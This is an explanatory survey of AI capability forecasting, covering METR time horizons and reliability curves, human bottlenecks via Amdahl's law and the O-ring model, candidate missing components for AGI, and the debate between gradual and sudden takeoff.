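The best-known measurements of AI performance on longer, more realistic tasks come from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, measured mainly at a 50% success rate. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

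METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model attempt each task six times. It fits a curve to the results, with t for human time, h for the 50% horizon and β for how steeply success falls:

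P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task, because people could solve them in parallel.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the values up to Claude Opus 4.6.

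| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In this series, the horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Growth sped up if the Opus 4.6 estimate is right, but METR's confidence interval for that estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. Growth from GPT-5's 3 hours to 5 hours would mean a doubling every eight months, and growth to 66 hours would mean a doubling every six weeks. The result is compatible with a slowdown, a continued trend or a large jump.

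The interval is wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails to set an upper limit, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones it had. When METR added a preview of Claude Mythos in May 2026, it warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable. Changing the tasks can also change a result considerably. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most values stayed within their earlier margins of error. GPT-5's value still rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to roughly 3 hours.

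Increasing a time horizon by the same factor is harder at some points on this scale than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A modest improvement in a model could therefore produce a large jump in its horizon between 2 and 30 minutes. This cannot explain why horizons have doubled faster since o1, because o1's horizon had already passed 30 minutes.

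On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

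### How much reliability the job demands

A 50% success rate is too low for much practical work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that METR's headline figure leaves out reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. Horizons at 80% success are much shorter. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.5, nine months later, they were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The horizon grew nearly fivefold at 50% but less than twofold at 80%.

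METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so it expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to do the same. It does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need. Its 50% horizon, T₅₀, would then work like the half-life of a radioactive element:

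P(success) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

If doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, would be 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured 80% horizon was 0.25 of its 50% horizon. Ord drew this curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer adjustable number, but he did not formally compare the two.

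In METR's data, people's success rates fell more slowly on longer tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, compared with a predicted 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but the pattern could also come from averaging results from people of different abilities.

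Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve to the data, in which λ sets the time scale and κ determines how the failure rate changes during a task:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and withdrew his constant-rate model. He noted that κ was near 0.6 for most models and had barely changed as models improved.

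The curve's shape matters a great deal outside the middle range. Here is what each value of κ implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| κ | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 120-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 6% |
| 0.37 | 34 minutes | Half a second | 20% |

METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it predicts a 99% horizon 20 times as long. If horizons double every four months, that difference is about 17 months of progress, so we cannot predict from the data more precisely than that when agents will do work of a given length with 99% reliability.

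### Whether better recovery could remove the limit

An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can last far longer than pⁿ suggests. If it repairs a share r of its errors, each action ruins the job with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), and the length it completes half the time becomes

n ≈ 0.69 / ((1 − p)(1 − r))

With 99% success per action, repairing half of all errors raises the task length from 69 actions to about 140. Repairing 90% raises it to about 690, and repairing 99% to about 6,900. At 100% there would be no limit. By this reasoning, horizons could grow faster than any exponential as recovery improves, and become infinite on a definite date. The definition of AGI seems to support this argument. People carry out projects that last years, so a system that matches them at work of any length has an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

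The argument depends on how recovery improves. If r, the share of errors a model repairs, rises by the same amount with each new model, the horizon grows by a larger factor each time, without limit as r approaches 1. But if each new model halves the share of errors it fails to repair, the horizon only doubles each time.

Some errors cannot be repaired. An agent cannot unsend an email, and it may never discover that it misunderstood the assignment. If 2% of errors are of this kind and the agent errs on 1% of its actions, its horizon cannot exceed about 3,500 actions, however good it gets at repairing the rest. Repairs also take further actions, which can fail.

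Recovering from mistakes does not give a model a skill it lacks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If success depended only on a task's length, and each attempt had an even chance, six attempts at a task would all end the same way only 3% of the time. Many long tasks are therefore impossible for a given model for reasons other than bad luck, and even if it could work indefinitely on the tasks it understands, it would be no better at the others.

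The measurements give the argument little support. Kwa and colleagues credit much of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. But for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted the growth much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The newest models might differ, but METR cannot measure their horizons well.

The values of κ below 1 may only reflect differences between tasks, even though they look like evidence that agents recover as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and half have a half-life of 16 hours, and each task's failure rate is constant over time. About 27% of attempts fail in the first hour. After 16 hours, nearly all the surviving attempts are on the easier tasks, and only about 4% of them fail in the next hour. The average failure rate falls sharply even though the rate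 for each task stays the same.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) showed that repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. If an agent's failure rate is constant, it should succeed twice in a row on a task as often as it succeeds once on a task twice as long. If two successes in a row are more common than one success on the longer task, the agent's failure rate rises as the task goes on.

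This was the case for all five frontier models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. Zhao found no evidence in either set that failure rates fall within a task. The analysis relies on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, and the same pattern would appear if difficulty grew faster than task length. Still, the analysis removes the main reason for reading Hamilton's curves as a sign of recovery.

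A sudden gain in error recovery could come from the harness. If a developer adds automatic tests that raise the share of repaired errors from 50% to 90%, the horizon grows fivefold with the same model. Marcus thinks much of recent progress probably came from such tools. In the running-sum experiment, removing earlier turns from the prompt reduced the damage that past mistakes caused. Such a change can produce a jump, but the size of the jump depends on how many errors the old harness let through, and a developer can get that gain only once.

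### The limit set by the part that people still do

Agents are much less reliable in everyday research than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used internal company data to estimate that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos reached the same success rate on tasks that take hours. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by timing people who are new to it, while a company's own experts work faster. METR's tasks are also unusually well specified, and software can check the results. In messier work, people still have to do much of the checking and deciding.

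By Amdahl's law, which Anthropic cites in its forecast, this remaining human work limits the overall speed. The table gives the overall speed-up when AI does its share of the work s times as fast as people.

| Share automated | s = 10 | s = 100 | s = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

Automating the last 1% of the work greatly increases overall speed only if AI is far faster than the people it replaces. If AI is 10 times as fast as people, automating that 1% makes the work about 9% faster. If it is 100 times as fast, the overall speed doubles, and if it is 10,000 times as fast, the overall speed increases a hundredfold.

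A jump also requires the human share to disappear abruptly, as when a company is stuck at 10% for years and then automates all of it in a month. While the human share is the main limit, halving it roughly doubles the speed, just as halving the error rate doubles the length of job an agent can complete. If a company halves the human share every year, its speed grows smoothly and exponentially until the speed of the AI itself becomes the limit.

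Amdahl's law concerns time, but a weak step can also ruin the quality of a result. The economist Michael Kremer described this in his O-ring model of 1993, which takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a simple form of the model, the value of a product depends on the quality of every task that goes into it, each between 0 and 1:

V = q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ

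Economists call such tasks complements, because doing one well makes the others worth more. Suppose a product takes ten tasks, each done at a quality of 0.8, and its value is those qualities multiplied together, or 0.11. If AI raises nine of them to 0.99, the value rises to 0.73. Raising the tenth to 0.99 as well would add 0.17, nearly seven times what the same improvement would have added before the other nine improved. If the tenth task failed completely, the product's value would fall to zero.

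If AI can do nine of the tasks cheaply and in large volume, competition drives down their price, and most of the value goes to whoever can do the tenth. Pay for that task could rise for years as AI improves, then fall quickly once AI can do it too. The people who do it might experience a sudden change even if the technology had been improving steadily.

Companies can soften this effect by reorganising the work. They can split a program into small parts that software can test, or drop a step whose benefit no longer justifies the delay. The easier the last human task is to work around, the less companies gain from automating it.

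### Review and judgement in AI research

Human code review, already a bottleneck at Anthropic, is one such limit. Suppose the company's engineers once spent 10% of their time on review, and each line still takes as long to check. Even if Claude wrote code instantly and the engineers did nothing but review it, they could produce at most ten times as much code as before.

AI can also review code, but it can safely replace human reviewers only if it catches errors that the writer misses. Suppose the model that writes the code misses 10% of its own errors, and a reviewer misses 10% of the errors in the code it's given. If their blind spots are unrelated, 1% of errors get through. If the reviewer is a copy of the writer with the same blind spots, 10% get through. A company under pressure could still remove human review, and its output would jump that day even though the AI's abilities hadn't changed.

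Research judgement, such as deciding which question to pursue, may be harder to automate. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a research direction. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November update, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

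These results suggest that judgement is still a weakness, but a count of useful designs could hide gradual improvement for the same reason exact scoring does. METR's "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is a more gradual measure. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. Agents are usually better value below that budget and people above it, because agents fall behind as problems get harder and budgets grow.

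METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that fail. Six AI models, each given up to $10,000, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original.

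If this budget grows gradually, companies can hand over judgement gradually too. An AI might first choose experiments that cost hundreds of dollars, then thousands, then millions, while people keep the largest decisions. The human share of the work would shrink, and there might be no single moment when AI acquired research judgement.

People who doubt that automation will cause a jump also point out that removing one bottleneck exposes the next. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI takes over its human tasks one by one, doing each 100 times as fast.

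| Task automated | Hours it took | Project time afterwards | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 50 | 50.5 hours | 2.0 |
| Analysing results | 20 | 30.7 hours | 3.3 |
| Reviewing code | 10 | 20.8 hours | 4.8 |
| Choosing experiments | 10 | 10.9 hours | 9.2 |

The remaining 10 hours are spent waiting for training runs. Automating the last human task nearly doubles the project's speed, about as much as automating the first one did. AI now does all the human work 100 times as fast, but the whole project is only 9 times as fast because the training runs take as long as before. The hundredfold gain in Amdahl's formula would require the training runs to speed up as well.

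The 10 hours are not a fixed limit, because AI researchers could shorten the wait by choosing smaller or more informative experiments. There is also some disagreement about how close the limits are. OpenAI expects scarce compute and hard-to-automate tasks to hold back its overall progress. METR investigated Anthropic in November 2026 and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check that conclusion.

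The last human task may also be a routine piece of engineering that is hard to automate, rather than research judgement. OpenAI reports that its agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models. With abilities this uneven, one such task could hold up an otherwise automated process, and a modest improvement in that skill would then speed up the whole process.

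## A new method or a missing component

Some researchers think that language models lack something AGI needs, and that neither scale nor better reliability will supply it. If they are right, progress could slow because of what is missing, then jump when someone adds it. The size of the jump would depend on what was missing and how many other abilities it improved.

### What critics think is missing

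Continual learning is the ability to keep learning skills after training. A developer could in principle keep adjusting a model's weights while it is in use, but training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In a June 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the lack of continual learning as his main reason for expecting AGI later than many people in the industry do. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then giving the next student written notes on what went wrong, and said no set of notes would teach anyone to play. According to *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, Altman also tied the arrival of AGI to continual learning at the GPT-5 press briefing that August.

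Long-term memory is a smaller requirement. A model with a good memory could look up what a client said in March, even if it had become no better at the work since then. Developers already supply some of this through the harness, which can save notes and put the relevant ones back into the prompt. People's memory of events is richer and better organised than a folder of notes, but the gap has been closing gradually.

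Learning from few examples is a third candidate. A model trained on ten trillion tokens is exposed to about 50,000 times as much language as a person who hears ten million words a year for twenty years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, so the weakness lies mainly in training, the slow process that sets the weights.

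The computer scientist Yann LeCun wants AI to plan with a world model, a network that predicts how an action will change a situation. The system tries out sequences of actions in the model and carries out the one that ends nearest its goal. The number of possible sequences grows very quickly with their length. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰. If the system first sets four intermediate goals, each five steps apart, it has only 100,000 sequences to search for each goal. This is called hierarchical planning, and its main difficulty is choosing good intermediate goals.

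In June 2025 LeCun's group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on video. After further training on a small amount of robot footage, it could plan simple actions such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. This is real progress, but these actions are far simpler to plan than a building project.

According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Gary Marcus thinks AGI will combine deep learning with something else. Marcus has long favoured symbolic methods, in which a program applies explicit rules to explicit facts. A language model that writes and runs a program already uses symbols in this sense, so developers have been adding this component through the harness too.

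*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that language models have made no progress on hierarchical planning, continual learning, data efficiency, generalisation, reliability or learning from video. That is hard to accept for reliability, at least, because METR's time horizon at 80% success rose about twelvefold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the preview of Claude Mythos, little more than a year later.

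### The 2025 survey of AI researchers

The survey that sceptics cite most often appeared in a March 2025 report by 24 researchers on the future of AI research, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents who rated how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

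The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If the share for AGI was somewhere between these, the 76% figure is based on answers from between 147 and 261 people.

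The question also covers all current approaches, but only the effect of scaling them up. A researcher who expected AGI in 2030 from language models plus one new training method could honestly have answered "very unlikely". By the spring of 2025, companies were already training models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the question leaves unclear whether that counts as a current approach. It also does not cover whether a missing piece would arrive suddenly.

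Its respondents may be better at identifying the gaps than at predicting how fast they will close. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel found that current systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked structured memory of events. The criticism of planning is much less accurate now, because time horizons have grown so much since. The panel itself gives a reason to be cautious about expert expectations when it writes that, five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of steering leading systems with instructions in plain English.

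### How reasoning models work

Developers have already changed their method once in the chatbot era, with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. These models differ from earlier ones in how they learn and in how much computation they use to answer.

The training uses problems whose answers software can check, such as solving competition mathematics problems or writing programs that must pass tests.

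1. The model makes a number of attempts at the same problem, each with its working written out.
2. A program marks every attempt right (1) or wrong (0).
3. The training program compares each mark with the average for the group:

advantage = (mark − group average) / standard deviation of the group

4. It raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest.

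If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.6. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. Useful habits, such as checking a step or abandoning a bad approach, become more common because attempts that contain them score better on average. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, as happened at first in Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiment.

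Extra computation per answer helps because a Transformer does a roughly fixed amount of work for each token. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of working gets about 1,000 times as much computation as one that answers in a single token, and it can use each intermediate result in the next step. Developers can also have the model try several times. If it solves a problem 40% of the time, at least one of ten attempts will be right with probability 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%. The model then needs a way to recognise the right attempt. Without one, it can take the most common answer, which helps only if its errors are spread across different wrong answers.

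The change looked like a leap on competition mathematics, but much less like one on Epoch AI's broader index. Weaker versions of the method had also existed for some time. Wei and colleagues reported gains from step-by-step reasoning in 2022, and OpenAI's own project had convinced Pachocki by mid-2023, well over a year before o1.

A new stage of training can also speed progress for a while because it starts small. Suppose it starts with 1% of the compute used for the original training, and developers increase that tenfold every five months. After ten months the two stages use equal compute, and after that the new one can grow only about as fast as the company's total supply of chips. Progress would be faster than the old trend during those ten months, then slow back towards it.

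The gains were also largest where software can check answers. AAAI describes how language models reason as plausible reasoning without guarantees, useful in many settings but risky in an agent that works unsupervised. So the closest real example of a new method brought a large and fairly quick improvement in some fields and a smaller one in others.

### Computing power built up for an old method

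A new method could have a much larger effect if it made better use of machines that companies already own. Researchers call this an overhang. Companies have built enormous data centres to train language models, and a better algorithm could run on all of them as soon as someone found it. Without an overhang, the method's effect would grow gradually as more chips became available.

The size of the resulting step depends on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by how efficiently the method uses it. If a new method is g times as efficient, and effective compute was already growing by a factor of a each year, then

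size of step in years = ln g / ln a

Suppose physical compute grows fourfold a year and ordinary software improvements contribute another factor of three, so that a = 12. Suppose also that each year's growth raises Epoch AI's index by 15 points, its recent trend.

| Efficiency gain | Years of progress at once | Points on the index |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.9 | 14 |
| 100 times | 1.9 | 28 |
| 1,000 times | 2.8 | 42 |

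A hundredfold gain would be easy to distinguish from a year of good ordinary progress, but a tenfold gain might not be, even though it would be a major achievement for any research group.

These figures assume the gain is the same at every scale, but methods can also differ in how fast they improve with compute. For example, an old method's removable loss might fall as C^(−0.05) and a new one's as 2 · C^(−0.10), where C is compute in arbitrary units.

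| Compute | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 10⁶ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10⁹ | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 10¹² | 0.25 | 0.13 |

A developer who compared the two methods at a thousand units of compute would reject the new one. If developers kept testing both and switched at a million units, where they are equal, the loss would start to fall faster but would not drop suddenly. If nobody tried the new method until compute had reached a billion units, the loss would drop at once to a level the old method would need about a thousand times as much compute to reach. This kind of overhang therefore occurs only if people overlook an idea, or test it only on small models, for a long time.

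Companies must also adopt the method quickly, and it must run well on their chips. AI research has become closely tied to specialized hardware, especially graphics processors, and an algorithm that used those chips poorly would lose much of its advantage. The method also can't require long tuning. If a hundredfold gain takes three years of tuning to achieve, the index rises by about 24 points a year over that period instead of 15. That is much faster growth, but still gradual enough that a company's managers could observe it as it happened.

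### Byrnes's forecast of a sudden takeoff

Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, describes the most extreme overhang in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His test of AGI is whether a system could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He expects language models will never pass, no matter how much more developers train them or what software they add. His forecast depends on this belief, which he says he doesn't argue for in the essay.

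He points to the brain as evidence that another method must exist. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he considers it more or less a single learning algorithm. Its design has to fit in the human genome, which is rather small. Yet people used the same brain that evolved on the savannah to invent farming, computers and rockets. Nobody can yet explain how the brain works, so at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

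A program that fits in the genome can still be very complicated. Three billion pairs of DNA letters, at two bits each, can hold about 750 megabytes. The brain proves that general intelligence can run on modest resources, but not that the program for it is short.

Based on his view of what the brain computes, Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch. Elsewhere he puts the requirement at a thousandth of what language models used in 2022. Measured against Google's PaLM, that would be about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, a ninth of what the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 needed. He expects 0 to 30 person-years of research, over 0 to 2 calendar years, between the first version that does anything impressive and superintelligence. At the low end, a single training run might pass both points in the same week.

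He puts the contrast with the usual forecast in terms of a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Most people who expect an intelligence explosion think optimisation power will grow enormously as AI contributes to the research. Byrnes expects that recalcitrance will collapse, so progress would be abrupt even if people did all the research.

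He argues that the resistance would be low because a brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself. Language models get much of their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but, in his view, limits them to existing human knowledge. He compares a brain-like system to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took little more. Children show the same capacity to work things out for themselves when they grow up without a grammatical language and create one together, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

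One objection is that someone would have found such a method by now, because if one graphics card is enough, thousands of laboratories and hobbyists have had the means for years. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit in them, though he offers Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases as ideas that could have come much earlier. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. These examples show that a simple idea can stay undiscovered, but not that this method exists.

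The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is the weakest part of the argument. Byrnes defends it by saying he cannot think of anything that would hold the new method back once it has mastered language and begun doing intellectual work. A reader commenting on *Foom & Doom 1* replies that many of the standard arguments for gradual progress apply just as well to methods other than language models, and that Byrnes's answers to them are not compelling. Early versions of a method usually have faults nobody anticipated, so failing to imagine a bottleneck is poor evidence that there will be none. Byrnes guesses that AGI is still 5 to 25 years away.

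### Apes, humans and the slightly worse version

Much of the intuition that AI systems are missing a component comes from human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two species separated recently in evolutionary terms. Yet human technology has gone far beyond the simple tools chimpanzees use, and has taken people to the moon. If a small biological change produced such a large gain in ability, a small change in an AI system might do the same.

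Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered this in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and the ability to do science and build a civilisation came as a side effect. Chimpanzees are nearly useless as scientists partly because they were never selected for being useful. Qualities that nobody is selecting for can change abruptly, because nobody has already made the easier improvements. AI developers select directly for usefulness, so it should improve more steadily.

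He argues more broadly that a slightly worse version of an impressive technology normally comes first and is already in use when the better one arrives. He made the claim testable by predicting that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so the economy would look extraordinary before the fastest phase began.

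Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long predicted a sudden takeoff, responds to the essay passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepts that a slightly worse version always exists but denies that its effect must be only slightly smaller. He points out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added little to earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in Go-playing strength. AlphaFold did not replace other methods of determining protein shapes, but AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start doing so. On apes, he replies that even though evolution had a different aim, a few changes to a chimpanzee's design made it general across a vast range of tasks. He argues that small changes to some designs yield large gains, and that AI researchers could also find such a design.

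Yudkowsky's examples show that smooth inputs don't guarantee smooth results. They are weaker as a basis for forecasting, because they are selected cases in which a threshold existed. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that his gradual takeoff is also much faster than any mainstream view predicts.

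Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* objects that much of the gap between chimpanzees and people comes from thousands of years of accumulated culture. In other species, what an animal learns dies with it, and only genes carry information to the next generation. Humans teach their children, so knowledge accumulates. On this reading, the brain that made culture possible did not have to be vastly better than a chimpanzee's. Language models already inherit that culture through their training text, so they can't make the same leap again.

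But today's models have a version of the ape's problem. Their weights stay fixed after training, so most of what they work out during one task is lost when the task ends. If Pope is right about evolution, his argument suggests that continual learning is more important than most other candidates.

Strong language models also change how Christiano's argument applies to a rival method. In 2018 a weak but general system would have found eager users. Now, as Byrnes observes, a new method will attract little money or attention until it can do things that language models can't. Its slightly worse versions may go unused, so the public might see nothing between a toy laboratory system and one better than the best chatbot. Its developers would see more of the intermediate progress if they tested it along the way.

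### How often new methods arrive

Alexander takes on the people who use a missing component as a reason not to worry about AGI. He lists neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and long reasoning in 2024. Then he asks how long the next discovery might take, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years should be expected to last about T more. In its usual form, the chance that the wait exceeds a further t years is

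P(wait > t) = T / (T + t)

The chance is one half when t = T. The chance that the wait has ended reaches 25% when t = T/3.

| Size of advance | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| As big as deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

So even someone who is sure that AGI needs another advance on the scale of the Transformer should give that advance a 25% chance of arriving by about 2029. Alexander thinks it will probably come sooner than the law implies, because the number of researchers has grown so fast. This is a good reason not to assume that AGI is more than a lifetime away just because it needs a new method.

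Lindy's law is a poor guide to the date of AGI because it uses a single number and no information about the problem. The list of past advances also depends on who writes it, and modest recent advances are easier to remember than modest old ones. Most importantly, the calculation estimates the wait for any advance as big as the Transformer, but the next one may not be the advance that AGI requires, and the wait will be longer if AGI requires two.

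Alexander expects a new method to continue the existing curve. He writes that new methods have tended to take over where old ones stopped turning scale into results, and that companies will not risk much on alternatives while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying ideas they already had, and progress would resume "from wherever it left off".

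His forecast of a smooth handover is in some tension with his argument that a company could give a new method enormous computing power almost at once. The Transformer took five years to reach ChatGPT mostly because developers had to scale up their computing, and they have now done that. But if companies neglect alternatives for years while their data centres grow, a new method may go untested until they have far more compute than it needs to beat the current one. Progress would then resume well above where it left off. His forecast holds if the new method is only a little better at the scale where companies adopt it.

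### Which components could cause a step

A missing component causes a jump in capability when a partial version is of little use, the full version improves many abilities at once, and companies can immediately apply it to what they have already built. The candidates differ a good deal on these points.

| Component | What stands in for it now | Likeliest result | What would produce a step |
|---|---|---|---|
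| Long-term memory | Saved notes, long prompts | The trend continues | Little short of a very poor harness suddenly improved |
| Continual learning | Notes, regular retraining | Change of slope | A way to pool what all copies learn |
| Planning with a world model | Plans written in words | The trend continues in desk work; faster progress in robotics | One model that works across many physical tasks |
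| Learning from few examples | More data, examples in the prompt | Change of slope | A hundredfold gain that works at full scale |
| A different learning algorithm | Nothing | Unknown | The efficiency that Byrnes expects |

Memory and planning can improve gradually, and agents have been getting better at both. Continual learning could improve gradually too. A model might retain what it learned for a day at first and later for a month, and it might learn facts before it can learn skills. Patel expects companies to release a broken early version of continual learning long before one that learns as people do, because they benefit from releasing improvements quickly.

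The effect of continual learning could still be dramatic. If 100,000 copies of a model each worked for a month and the developer could merge what they had learned, the model would gain over 8,000 years of experience. The copies would still have to do the work first, and some of their lessons would overlap. Customers would probably see the model improve every week, possibly much faster than before, rather than in a single jump.

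Among the components that critics name, learning from few examples is the most likely to produce a true step. A model that needed a hundredth of the data would improve first in fields where data are scarce, which include much of science and most of the work inside any particular company. Developers could retrain with the text and machines they already have. However, researchers have worked on data efficiency for decades and have usually made modest gains. Even a tenfold gain would raise Epoch AI's index by less than a year's progress.

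## Jumps in earlier technologies and in AI benchmarks

Technologies occasionally improve in sudden jumps. To judge how likely a jump is in AI, the research group AI Impacts searched 38 historical trends for such jumps, including trends in building height, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the strength of chess programs. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each put some measure of technology more than a century ahead of its earlier trend.

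### Ten steps of more than a century

The researchers measured how far each new record stood above the earlier trend, in years of progress at the old rate. They projected that trend by extending the earlier records as a straight line or an exponential. They ignored steps of less than 10 years and called steps of more than 100 years large. Grace then judged whether each step was robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. Another five events produced robust steps of 10 to 100 years. A further 48 events departed from trends that were too short, noisy or patchy for the departure to mean much.

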